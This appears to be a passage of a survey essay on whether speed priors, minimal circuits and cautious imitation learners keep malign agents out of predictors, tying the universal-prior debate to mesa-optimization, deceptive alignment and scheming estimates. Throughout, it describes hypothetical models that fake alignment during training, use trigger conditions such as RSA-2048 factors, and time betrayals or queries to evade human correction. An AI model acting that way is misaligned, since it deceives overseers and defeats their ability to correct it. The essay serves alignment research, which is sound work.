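But if the predictor only reasons about agents in general, no single civilisation has much reason to manipulate it. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a civilisation that carries out the manipulation gains nothing by it, because the predictor only estimates what agents of that kind tend to do. The agents have a motive only if they treat their choice as settling what all similar agents will do, and agents who reason that way also have nostalgebraist's reason to leave the prior alone.

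## Does penalising running time keep the agents out?

A simulated civilisation may need billions of years to evolve, but the universal prior doesn't penalise its program for running time. One repair is to add a penalty. Bushnaq's version of the prior sets a hard time limit, while a speed prior gradually reduces the weight of slower programs without excluding them. Whether this removes the agents depends on how steeply the weight falls, and on which programs have the most weight once the simulated universes lose theirs.

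### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber based his 2002 speed prior on an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST runs each program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1000 steps first finishes in phase 20, and so does a 15-bit program that needs 32 steps. The phase number is roughly the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so halving the running time offsets one extra bit of length.

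To draw a string from Schmidhuber's prior, pick phase i with probability 2^(−i), then toss coins to pick one of the programs in that phase. The program's length enters twice, once through the phase number and once through the coin tosses. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor the result is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2·length(p)) / time(p, x),

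where the sum runs over the programs that print x, and time(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to do so. They propose a variant that counts the length once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x).

Under S_Kt, all the data that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Schmidhuber's prior has the same property up to a constant.

Filan and colleagues proved that if some program prints a sequence in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length), then the number of errors either prior makes grows only with the logarithm of that length. They proved a similar bound for S_Kt when the source is random, but suspect that Schmidhuber's version has no such bound, because counting program length twice doubles the penalty for every random bit.

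If a 1000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits, then S_Kt's log loss over the first trillion bits is at most 1000 + 2 × 40 = 1080 bits, compared with 1000 for the universal prior. Both bounds easily allow for an agent that needs to tell only one well-timed lie.

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior is computable, but Filan and colleagues' methods take time exponential in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for S_Kt. They also proved that no polynomial-time method exists for either. The proof uses a contrarian sequence like Wentworth's, in which each bit is the opposite of what the prior predicts. If the prior could be computed in polynomial time, so could the sequence, and the prior should then predict it with few errors, which contradicts how the sequence was built. Agents inside a fast program therefore can't, in general, compute the speed prior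 they want to influence, which is the difficulty nostalgebraist raised.

### What a step costs

A logarithmic penalty on running time is lenient. A much harsher rule multiplies a program's weight by some number β below 1 for every step it takes. With β = 0.999, the penalty for a thousand steps is about 1.4 bits.

| Running time in steps | Logarithmic charge | Charge with β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
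| 10^6 | 20 bits | 1443 bits |
| 10^15 | 50 bits | 1.4 × 10^12 bits |
| 10^60 | 199 bits | 1.4 × 10^57 bits |

The logarithmic rule penalises a civilisation that needs 10^60 steps by about 200 bits, more than the 128 bits that specify Xu's 16-byte universe. But it penalises an intended hypothesis that simulates physics from the beginning at the same rate. If both programs take 10^60 steps, the penalties cancel. If the agents' program is a million times slower, because the agents have to simulate the user's world inside their own, its penalty is only 20 bits larger.

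Schmidhuber's version favours short programs even more strongly because it counts length twice. A program 100 bits shorter than its rival gets more weight unless it is at least 2^200 (about 10^60) times slower, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) under S_Kt.

A fast model of the camera's surroundings would not have to simulate a universe. If it cut the running time from 10^60 steps to 10^15, a logarithmic penalty would shrink by about 150 bits, enough to offset 19 extra bytes of program. That is very little space to describe a warehouse, so the relative weight of the simulated universes changes little.

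The harsher rule removes all of them, including the intended physical model. The remaining programs predict the camera's output without simulating much. Some store many details about the warehouse, and others compute them as they run.

### Store it or work it out

A speed penalty might discourage scheming because scheming takes time. A deceptive model has to work out what its trainers want as well as what it wants itself, and *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes the claim that a sharp penalty might "squeeze out" this extra thinking.

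*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from April 2022, develops this for mesa-optimizers, learned models that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. It compares three programs:

- An honest program stores a good approximation of the objective that training rewards, and pursues it.
- A program with a trigger stores the same approximation, a different objective of its own, and a test for whether training is over. For example, it might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge, and change sides when it finds them.
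- A simple schemer stores only a very simple objective of its own. In each episode it works out that it has to pass training first, and then what training rewards.

The program with a trigger is both longer and slower than the honest one, so any mixture of the two penalties favours the honest program. The simple schemer is shorter than the honest program but slower, so the result depends on the relative weight given to bits and steps. The post argues that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because any search has to consider wrong candidates. It recommends giving a model very little thinking time at first and adding more only until it performs well, so that the schemer never gets the time it needs. This wouldn't help with a model that keeps a memory between episodes, since it could work out its strategy once and reuse it. The post presents its view of the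 relative weight as an intuition and asks readers for evidence.

Under S_Kt the intuition is wrong. Storing a 40-bit fact adds 40 bits to a program's penalty. Finding it by trying all 2^40 candidates makes the program at most about 2^40 times slower, which also adds 40 bits. A cleverer search that needs only a million tries adds about 20, so apart from the code for the search, working the fact out adds about 20 fewer bits than storing it. A logarithmic penalty on running time therefore favours programs that work facts out over programs that store them, and the post's conclusion requires a steeper penalty.

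### A program that does science

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Jessica Taylor doubted that a speed prior would be enough. Taylor was worried about "zoos", physical copies of Earth, like the copies of Predictoria that Adversaria builds. A speed penalty would count against the zoo hypothesis if a program had to simulate the whole civilisation around the planet, which the honest hypothesis doesn't require. But a program can instead estimate how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, and such reasoning can be both short and fast.

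A commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to determine what they would make the planet's inhabitants write. That is true if the program has to reproduce one civilisation's message exactly, but a program that only has to predict what aliens would usually want can skip the simulation, as Matolcsi's oracle does.

The same question came up in more detail when Michael Cohen posted a design for a powerful but harmless AI and offered prizes for good comments. In Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the AI sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who rewards it for its answers. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the AI does to the outside world can affect the rewards it is trying to earn. But the AI has to learn this from data, and a false world-model could still give it a reason to interfere. Cohen's first version used a prior that multiplied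 a world-model's weight by β for every step it took per episode. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment on how few bits it takes to describe simulated aliens who predict accurately.

Christiano objected that a scientist can discover the laws of physics and then use them to design a prediction algorithm that runs fast but is full of approximations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws take 1000 bits to state, the scientist takes 99,000, and the fast algorithm takes a million if written down directly. A program containing the laws and the scientist is then 900,000 bits shorter than the algorithm, because the scientist can work out the algorithm. Under S_Kt, this program gets more weight than the algorithm written directly unless it is 2^900,000 times slower. With β = 0.999, it loses that advantage after about 600 million extra steps, which an ordinary processor can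 run in less than a second.

Cohen answered that the speed prior also contains a "do science" program, which should be shorter than a program that does science and then turns on its users. Christiano agreed that the prior contains such a program, but he worried that this program would end up making the predictions, and that whatever does the science inside it might be an agent with its own goals. Such an agent can decide to turn on the users without a separate instruction to do so, as Xu argued about evolved civilisations.

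A program might also do science without containing any agents. Cohen suggested one that searches for the first algorithm that approximates physics well enough within a set number of steps. Christiano replied that a time penalty would give an exhaustive search almost no weight, so the search would have to be clever, and a consequentialist is a clever way to search. He asked for a procedure that would beat each consequentialist on either speed or length. Cohen had no specific procedure in mind, but pointed out that many of the powerful algorithms people use have short descriptions. Sorting algorithms and gradient descent do, but nobody has found a similarly short and powerful algorithm for discovering physics.

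### Running at full speed

Cohen also expected agents to be slow, because an algorithm that creatures run on a computer inside a simulated universe should take far longer than the same algorithm run directly. Cohen was 75 per cent confident that the slowdown would be egregious. Dai accepted this for evolved life, which left the concern that a program might contain an AI written directly into its code, with no simulated universe around it.

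Cohen thought that even this AI would be at a disadvantage, because a system that can run any algorithm runs each one more slowly than a machine built for it. Christiano replied that some programming languages let a running program write new code and execute it at full speed. Even a civilisation could do this if the code for its physics contained the right kind of bug. Dai pointed out that other languages don't allow this. Christiano agreed, and was willing to use one of those if it made the prior safer.

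Dai then suggested that the AI could have its most important routines built in. Cohen answered that each built-in routine makes the program longer. Eventually the AI is reduced to a prediction routine and an instruction to misbehave, which together are longer than the routine alone. This covers both extremes, the slow civilisation and the bare routine, but doesn't show that every compromise between them loses. Cohen asked for examples that might win.

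Choosing β is a separate problem. If β is tiny, the best model outputs random bits, which is harmless but useless. As β rises, the system becomes more capable, and at some point agents may improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty on their running time. Dai asked whether any value of β would let the system explain how to build a safe AI without also letting agents in, and how anyone could find that value when overshooting even once might be disastrous. Cohen proposed starting with a low β and raising it slowly, but this still requires knowing where to stop.

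Dai also noticed that the penalty applies to the steps per episode, so it stays fixed as episodes accumulate, while the evidence for more accurate models keeps growing. Whatever the value of β, the system will eventually move on to slower, more accurate models. Christiano thought the only good arguments for safety applied in the limit where simplicity doesn't count and only speed matters, because that limit eliminates all reasoning.

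### Charging for memory instead

Christiano also found a loophole in the first version, which penalised a world-model's running time but not that of the program that wrote out the world-model's description. If the intended physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode and β is below 0.999, the penalty reduces its weight by a factor of at least e^(10^12). A rival program could use the same physics to compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, without penalty, and store them in a table. This adds only the bits needed to specify N, and short programs can specify enormous numbers. The time penalty would therefore have no effect until N was larger than almost any number that a trillion-bit program could output. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that agents would dominate the first version at about one in five.

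Cohen replaced the prior twice. One replacement, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), penalises memory use. Each world-model is limited to ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, with no limit between episodes, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ. A model that tracks how the AI's answers are changing the outside world during the episode needs more cells than one that treats that world as frozen until the episode ends, so it gets less weight.

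"Benign" has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in the rest of this debate. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything that the AI's actions cause outside the room during the episode. Cohen and colleagues proved that as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually uses only benign models approaches one. The proof assumes that every model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true model, and a harsh enough penalty eventually excludes models that need more memory than the true one.

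The argument's claims about agents rest entirely on that assumption. As evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues looked at entries that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for game-playing and control programs, and found that the programs used more memory in larger environments. This supports the idea that modelling more takes more space, but we can infer little from it about an agent that has a motive to save memory. The assumption is plausible for nearly exact models, but a practical predictor would use rough ones, and a rough model of the room could leave enough memory for something else.

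The result also concerns only the limit, and doesn't give an episode by which the AI becomes safe. One commenter on the first version argued that the penalty is hardly needed in the limit, because a model can make wrong predictions about what the AI actually does only finitely many times. Cohen wanted safety that didn't depend on learning from dangerous mistakes, but the commenter doubted that the theorem provided it.

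### The smallest circuit

Boolean circuits are a natural way to express Christiano's limit, where only computation counts. A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate does one operation, so a calculation repeated a thousand times needs a thousand copies of its gates, and a small circuit can't do a long computation the way a short program can. Taylor reports a similar observation by Christiano about neural networks. If every connection has its own parameter, each step of computation needs its own parameters, and the network is probably benign. A large convolutional network, which reuses the same parameters across an image, could simulate the Game of Life and so has the original problem.

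In 2018, Christiano asked in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", an agent with goals of its own. It seems that it shouldn't, because the daemon uses gates to decide whether to cooperate, and a circuit that simply cooperated wouldn't need them. But if the daemon's workings are scrambled, there may be no efficient way to find and remove those gates, which rules out the most obvious kind of proof.

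Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argued a year later that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. The argument goes like this:

1. Take a large set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples". Each has its own states, actions and rewards.
2. Consider the smallest circuit whose average score over the whole set reaches some target. Assume that it works by searching for a good policy for the task it has been given, and then running that policy.
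3. Assume that on at least one task the search finds a deceptive policy.
4. Combine the tasks into one big task. It begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random and then continues exactly as that task would.
5. A circuit's score on the big task equals its average score on the original ones. The smallest circuit that reaches the target is therefore the same circuit as before.
6. The big task sometimes begins with the task on which that circuit finds a deceptive policy. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

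The construction in steps 4 to 6 is correct but proves very little on its own. A commenter pointed out that it uses no property of deception or search, so it would work equally well for circuits that play chess badly. It shows that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to a question about single tasks, and the rest of the argument depends on the two assumptions.

The first assumption is that a general search takes fewer gates than storing a separate solution for each task. To use invented numbers, if each separate solution takes 1000 gates and a general learning algorithm takes a million, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1000 tasks. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that the pressure that removes deception should also remove the search and leave good shortcuts wired in directly. Hubinger's counterexample was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped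 function. With enough possible functions, it is hard to see what could beat a search that moves downhill. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would lose there, but still expected problem-specific shortcuts to beat general learning.

The second assumption brings the simplicity prior back. The penalty on computation limits the size of the circuit but not the size of the policy it finds. A fast search returns whatever is easiest to find, and if real data favour simple explanations, a good search will favour simple policies. Something like the universal prior then governs which policy the circuit finds. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Designers would need a penalty that also makes the circuit search only for small circuits, and nobody had one. He still thought that penalising running time might be part of a solution.

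So a steep penalty on running time doesn't rule out agents, though the agent in Hubinger's scenario is different because it doesn't evolve in another universe or know about the prior. Whether a search inside a real trained network would find a scheming agent, and how much running time the scheming would add, are questions for inner alignment.

### Short physics and fast bridge rules

Kosoy proposed using both penalties, each on a different part of the hypothesis. The laws of physics are probably short but may be very slow to run. The bridge rule is probably quick to apply but may take many bits to describe. Kosoy's prior draws the two separately:

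1. Draw a program from the universal prior, to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number n, from a distribution in which very large numbers are fairly common.
3. Fill in at random the rule table of a finite automaton with n states. This is a simple machine whose only memory is which state it is in.
4. Pass the program's output through the automaton.

The agents' main advantage was that their signal is easier to point to than an ordinary camera. In Kosoy's prior every hypothesis gets a long bridge rule, so needing only a short one helps much less. The new prior differs from the universal prior only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore, but Kosoy noted that the agents' advantage is only a constant factor too. Kosoy expected to be able to prove that two agents who use this prior in the same universe, with roughly the same information, end up with similar beliefs, but the proposal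 was a sketch and did not include a proof.

Christiano had considered something similar but found a problem with giant universes. A very short program can run all possible programs side by side. If long bridge rules carried no penalty, a bridge rule could pick out the output of any one of them, and the restriction to fast rules would have no effect. Kosoy replied that the rules do carry a penalty, because their tables are random. The chance that a random table with m states contains a particular n-state machine is about m^(−n). For n = 100 and m = 1000, this is a penalty of about 1000 bits, while writing a 100-bit program directly into the physics adds only 100.

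That answers the objection about giant universes, but Christiano had a more general one. Besides the problem with the bridge rule, the universal prior doesn't account for which decisions are important, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He worried that an attacker would exploit any flaw the designers failed to fix. He preferred to make the predictor as good at reasoning as the agents inside its hypotheses, so that if they can work out that some decisions matter more than others, it can too, and can adjust its own weights.

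Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless. A prior biased towards a certain kind of universe gives extra weight to agents in such universes, but those agents will tend to have the same bias and will spend their effort on universes like their own. This reasoning holds only if the agents share the bias. In Christiano's original story they don't, because they gain their advantage by working out what the user's prior gets wrong.

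## How did the argument enter the inner alignment debate?

Kosoy sketched that combined prior in the comments on Cohen's 2021 post, which offered a formal solution to the inner alignment problem. The post addressed the danger of a trained model with goals of its own, not that of a civilisation in another universe. Christiano and others had connected the two dangers for years, at first by using the same word for both.

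### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The argument entered the inner alignment debate through the word "daemon". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an online encyclopedia entry probably from 2016, explains that strong optimization pressure on a system can turn the system into an optimizer, or daemon. For example, natural selection shaped DNA for reproduction and eventually produced human brains. Their goals once correlated well with reproduction but no longer reliably do, so humans are daemons of natural selection. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai sent to a mailing list in December 2003.

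In *Open question* (2018), Christiano considered someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well and then relies on it. The search may return a daemon, a consequentialist that predicts well perhaps because it has realised that only good predictors survive. Christiano was "pretty convinced" that Solomonoff induction had this problem, and suspected that some realistic learning procedures had it too, "though in a different shape".

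In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed a different form of the argument. They dropped the word "daemon" because it came from discussions of human evolution and made people think of these systems as human. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

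Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters step by step to improve its score. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network itself searches for options that score well on some objective, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-optimizer's objective match the one that training rewards. The outer alignment problem is to make the rewarded objective match what the programmers want.

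In an interview on AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then put in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to reach the exit and one that learned to reach the arrow behave identically in training.

Researchers have seen this kind of mistake. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger described an agent that was supposed to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go to the edge. Moving the coin around during training would correct this, because the agent wasn't hiding anything.

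Deceptive alignment is harder to correct. Suppose the maze model's goal is to reach the arrow, but it has learned that training selects for reaching the exit. If it goes to the arrow now, training will change its goal. So it goes to the exit until its trainers can no longer correct it, then heads for the arrow. Simulated agents in the universal prior follow the same strategy by predicting accurately until a lie is worthwhile.

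### What carries over from the universal prior

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) gives a short version of the argument. A rich space of models contains some malign mesa-optimizers, and some of these score very well. A powerful search keeps only the models that score very well, so it may return a malign one. The same reasoning applies to the universal prior, with Bayesian updating in place of the search.

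Both arguments also need a reason why an agent would do well against models that aren't agents. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. A route through a maze with 10,000 junctions, each with two possible exits, takes 10,000 bits to store. If a general maze-solving routine takes 2,000 bits (an invented figure), a learner that favours short programs will prefer the routine, even if it only ever sees one maze.

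They also offer a toy model of why varied tasks should favour mesa-optimizers. Measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can supply P bits, and the environment has N situations that each need a different policy. Producing a model that does x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of training's bits. The rest are divided among the N situations, so each situation gets

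(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Another bit of searching by the model is worthwhile as long as it uses up fewer than N bits of training. With a thousand situations, training can spend almost a thousand bits on it and still come out ahead. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and it only explains why a network might search, not why it would search for the wrong thing.

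Much of Christiano's original argument doesn't carry over. No universe has to evolve inside the network, and a mesa-optimizer is the network itself rather than a creature living in one part of it. The agents in the universal prior made up for the bits that specified their universe by choosing which data to predict. A network has to do well on whatever data its trainers provide, so it gets no anthropic update, and the estimates of how many bits that update saves don't apply. The motive is also less exotic, since a mesa-optimizer's goal can concern the world where it runs rather than influence over other universes.

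The universal prior combines the predictions of many programs, so a malign program with 1 per cent of the weight rarely changes the combined prediction. But training usually ends with a single network. If training has a 1 per cent chance of producing a malign network, there is a 1 per cent chance that a malign network makes every decision.

Wentworth argued in the comments on Demski's prospectus that the universal prior's problem is one of outer alignment, not inner alignment. He imagined a Dr Nefarious who wants to manipulate other agents through their models of him. If a predictor correctly reports what he will do, he can influence whoever reads the report, but a report with no information about him is useless. Even a perfect search for the best predictor has this problem, so Wentworth blamed the combination of objective, prior and data, which he counted as outer alignment. He thought inner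 alignment covers only agents that exploit an imperfect search. Demski replied that a problem can be of both kinds, and that somebody has to solve the malign prior problem whatever its label.

### Is an honest model always simpler?

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski argues against relying on training for simplicity to avoid models with hidden goals. This defence assumes that such a model would be more complex than an honest one, since it has to represent the goal as well as the world. Demski calls the idea "exactly wrong", because nobody knows how to prove it. If someone could, designers could avoid the inner alignment problem by using the simplest model that fits the data.

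One reason for doubt is that a model may need most of the machinery for scheming just to predict what people write. It has to represent goals and plans, and if the text covers enough of the world, it may also have to represent how people train AI systems. A deceptive model can then reuse these parts without making its description longer.

Demski also suggests that a short piece of extra code might turn any honest model into a treacherous one. This alone still leaves the honest model slightly shorter. The suggestion matters because Occam's razor, even with a good prior, only gives reason to expect the truth to be among the shortest models that fit, not necessarily to be the shortest.

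Penalising running time may not help if the system has to run for years. Suppose a traffic control system will act against its users once it has reversed a cryptographic hash, which takes a lot of computation. Demski points out that the system can spread this work over many steps and so stay under any limit on computation per step.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take another approach, which doesn't depend on the honest model being simplest. Their system learns to imitate a human demonstrator, and asks the human to act whenever its leading models of that human disagree. It works like this:

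1. Give every model of the demonstrator a prior weight, and update the weights each time the demonstrator acts.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
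4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, hand the decision to the demonstrator.

If three models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and action B the rest, the lowest values are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The imitator takes each action with its lowest probability and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4. A malign model among the three can therefore make the imitator less likely to take an action, but not more likely. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

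The main assumption is that the true model has some prior weight w and that α is well below w. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is then at most α/w, or 0.1 per cent if α is a thousandth of w. But someone has to estimate w, and Cohen and colleagues give no general guidance on how to do it.

They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

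|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

A finite sum of cubes still allows an unlimited number of questions. For example, if θ at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2000 times in the first million steps and never stop completely. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control, provided the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it. The connection is weak, though, because once the demonstrator's probability is small enough, squaring it (from one in a trillion to one in a trillion trillion, say) reduces the bound on the imitator's probability only by a factor of about eight.

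Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. They used about half a million possible models of the agent and set α to 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client ever left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50, so the method can do far better than its guarantee. But each model was only a list of twelve probabilities and couldn't plan a betrayal, so the experiment didn't test the method against malign models.

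### A hundred bits in a trillion

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) presented the theorem to alignment researchers as a limit on what mesa-optimizers could accomplish. Christiano responded with a hard case in which there are N models of the human, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one of these decisions, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action, and nobody knows in advance which decision it will be. On each of the others, a single wrong model objects to the correct action and the rest recommend it. Every decision therefore looks the same to the imitator, with one model disagreeing with all the others, so it has to ask the human every time. If the models have equal weight, the number of questions is the inverse of the true model's weight. That number would be astronomical for a detailed model of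 a person.

Cohen agreed that this could happen in theory but found it preposterous in practice. Most wrong models are bad at predicting people, so a few answers from the human should eliminate many of them at once. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining weight, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining models can predict the human well, whether or not they always do. The outcome then depends on how much weight the malign ones have compared with the true one.

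Kosoy's comment in the same thread makes this precise for a simple case with two possible actions, where every model predicts one of them with certainty. Let δ be a lower bound on the true model's weight, and ε an upper bound on the combined weight of all the malign models. The algorithm first discards every model whose initial weight is below δ. It then takes an action if that action's total weight exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks.

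This is safe as long as a predictor without malign models would be safe, because malign models with a combined weight of ε can't overcome a lead greater than ε. While the total weight is much larger than ε, the two sides must be nearly equal whenever the system asks, so each answer removes about half of the weight. Once the total is down to about ε, each answer removes at least one model, with a weight of at least δ. The number of questions is therefore roughly

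log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the malign models have a thousand times the true model's weight, the human has to answer about a thousand questions after the first phase. Christiano accepted this analysis but saw a significant chance that this ratio of weights, ε/δ, is 2^100 or more. The human might then have to answer about 10^30 questions, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion questions a second. If the human sometimes acts at random, malign models can make small shifts in probability instead of obvious errors, and Christiano expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio in that case.

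He took such a large ratio seriously because the models are large. If a model takes a trillion bits, 100 bits is one ten-billionth of its length. It would be surprising if the shortest honest model and the shortest treacherous one were even closer in length than that. This is a good reason to expect a large gap, but it doesn't show which model is shorter.

Cohen still thought the honest model was probably shorter, because a treacherous one has to contain a part that works out the right answer. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it writes that part and then runs it, as in Xu's exec example. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, which is a smaller version of the original dispute over the universal prior.

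A large ratio of malign to true weight also doesn't guarantee many questions. Cohen noted that even if a single malign model has n times the true model's weight, one question is enough to stop its betrayal. The malign weight can use up the human's time only if it is divided among many models that lie at different moments. Cohen expected these models to choose the same few valuable moments, because no single model gains anything by helping to use up the human's time. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid a moment when so many others were lying that the system would almost certainly ask.

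If the method works as intended, though, the system never accepts a malign model's false prediction. A malign model that accounts for this has no reason to disagree with the true model, unless its goal is to trigger a query.

### When the question is the attack

Kosoy's analysis assumes that asking the human can't make a safe situation dangerous. Demski thought the failure of this assumption was probably the deal-breaker. For example, a self-driving car might stop to ask for instructions in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. A malign model could also wait for a moment when the human was likely to give poor feedback, or when the question itself would start a chain of events that furthered its goals. Christiano raised the related problem that waiting may not be safe if many aligned systems stop to ask at once.

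Demski also objected to the general approach of acting only when several models agree, partly because running 100 models takes 100 times as much computation as running one. Demski suggested that if a training method produces a safe model 10 per cent of the time, about ten models might be enough. But ten independent training runs would include a safe model only 65 per cent of the time, and it would take 29 to reach 95 per cent. The runs probably wouldn't be independent, because a flaw in the training method may make every model malign, even with different random starting values.

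Another objection is that the imitator may not have an exact model of the person it imitates. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that it can, because an imitator can be bigger than the person. Demski found this unrealistic, since even a brain with 100 neurons, each with ten possible settings, would have 10^100 possible configurations to consider. If the models are only approximate, the best honest one will sometimes be wrong when a malign one is right, and may eventually drop out of the group. The remaining models could then agree on a harmful action.

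Designers also can't keep the system in a safe environment until it has stopped making queries. As with Solomonoff induction, nobody can compute how long that would take, so a query could come at any time.

### The prior and the path

Cohen's method compares many models, but an ordinary training run produces one. Which model it produces depends on the training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to choose some models over others that fit the data equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two extreme views of these biases. In the first, training nearly always finds the simplest model that fits, so different runs produce essentially the same model. In the second, the result depends on the path training takes, including which abilities the network learns first.

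Hubinger found evidence for and against the idea that the path of training matters. Copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, sometimes gave very different results on new tasks, and identical set-ups in reinforcement learning can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. Both results suggest that the path matters. The evidence against comes from some networks trained on arithmetic, which seem to make no progress for a long time and then arrive at exactly the right algorithm.

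Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent finds a given solution with how often it appears among random settings of the network's weights that fit the data. The two probabilities were similar. This suggests that training behaves somewhat like sampling from a prior, and that the details of gradient descent matter less. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view but considered the alternative quite possible too.

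If training finds the simplest model, the argument closely resembles the one about the universal prior. Hubinger assumes that an honest and a deceptive model both understand the world and the trainers' wishes, and need planning routines of about the same length. The models then differ in length mainly because of their goals. The honest model needs the particular goal its trainers had in mind, while a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one.

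A commenter objected that a deceptive model also needs some way to find the trainers' goal in its own model of the world, because it has to pursue that goal throughout training. It could work this out each time instead of storing it, which would save bits but take longer. Hubinger accepted that a bias towards fast models would favour honest ones, but doubted that a training method with such a bias could compete with ordinary methods.

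If the path that training takes matters, simplicity is no longer the main consideration. Early in training, a network might learn a rough goal, such as going to the arrow. As it learns more, it may realise that it is in training. It can then score better either by correcting its goal or by keeping the goal and deliberately trying to score well. Hubinger compares how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves the score, since gradient descent tends to follow the steepest route. He concludes that training favours deception whether or not the path matters.

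Gradient descent may also miss an agent that would score very well. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that gradient descent moves in small steps, and that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm improves the score at all. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it gives every program its weight from the start. The existence of a short, accurate, malign program is therefore a more direct threat to Solomonoff induction than to a trained network.

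Demski warned against relying on the details of either story. One researcher had proposed making networks cooperative early in training, so that any goals they developed later would at least be mild. Another thought that mesa-optimizers would appear only in systems rewarded for pursuing goals, not in systems that just predict text. Demski thought both stories illustrated a more basic problem: no one can show what goals a training process will produce, and refuting either story wouldn't change that.

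### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) estimates the probability that training produces a schemer, which Carlsmith defines as a model that performs well in training largely as a way of getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. This excludes a model that deceives its overseers only to get a reward in the current episode. The estimate is for a system that is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals coherently and knows that it is in training. Developers first train it to predict data and then use human feedback on varied, long-term tasks in the real world. Carlsmith put the probability that such a system would be a schemer at about 25 per cent.

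One argument for expecting scheming is that many more goals may lead to it than to honesty. A schemer can have almost any goal, provided that performing well in training would help it get power, while an honest model needs a goal close to the one that training rewards. Training may therefore seem more likely to produce a schemer. But Carlsmith notes that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which might lower their scores, and that scheming may not be a good way to get power.

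Others have given much lower estimates. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment requires a model to have four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. *The best way to align an LLM* suggests that inner alignment may now be basically solved.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that counting possible goals or programs is weak evidence about what gradient descent will find. The same kind of counting would imply that neural networks can't generalize. If a network is trained on half of the million or so strings of 20 bits, each labeled yes or no, 2^524,288 rules fit the training data, and nearly all of them do no better than chance on the other half. But when the labels follow a simple pattern, networks often learn it.

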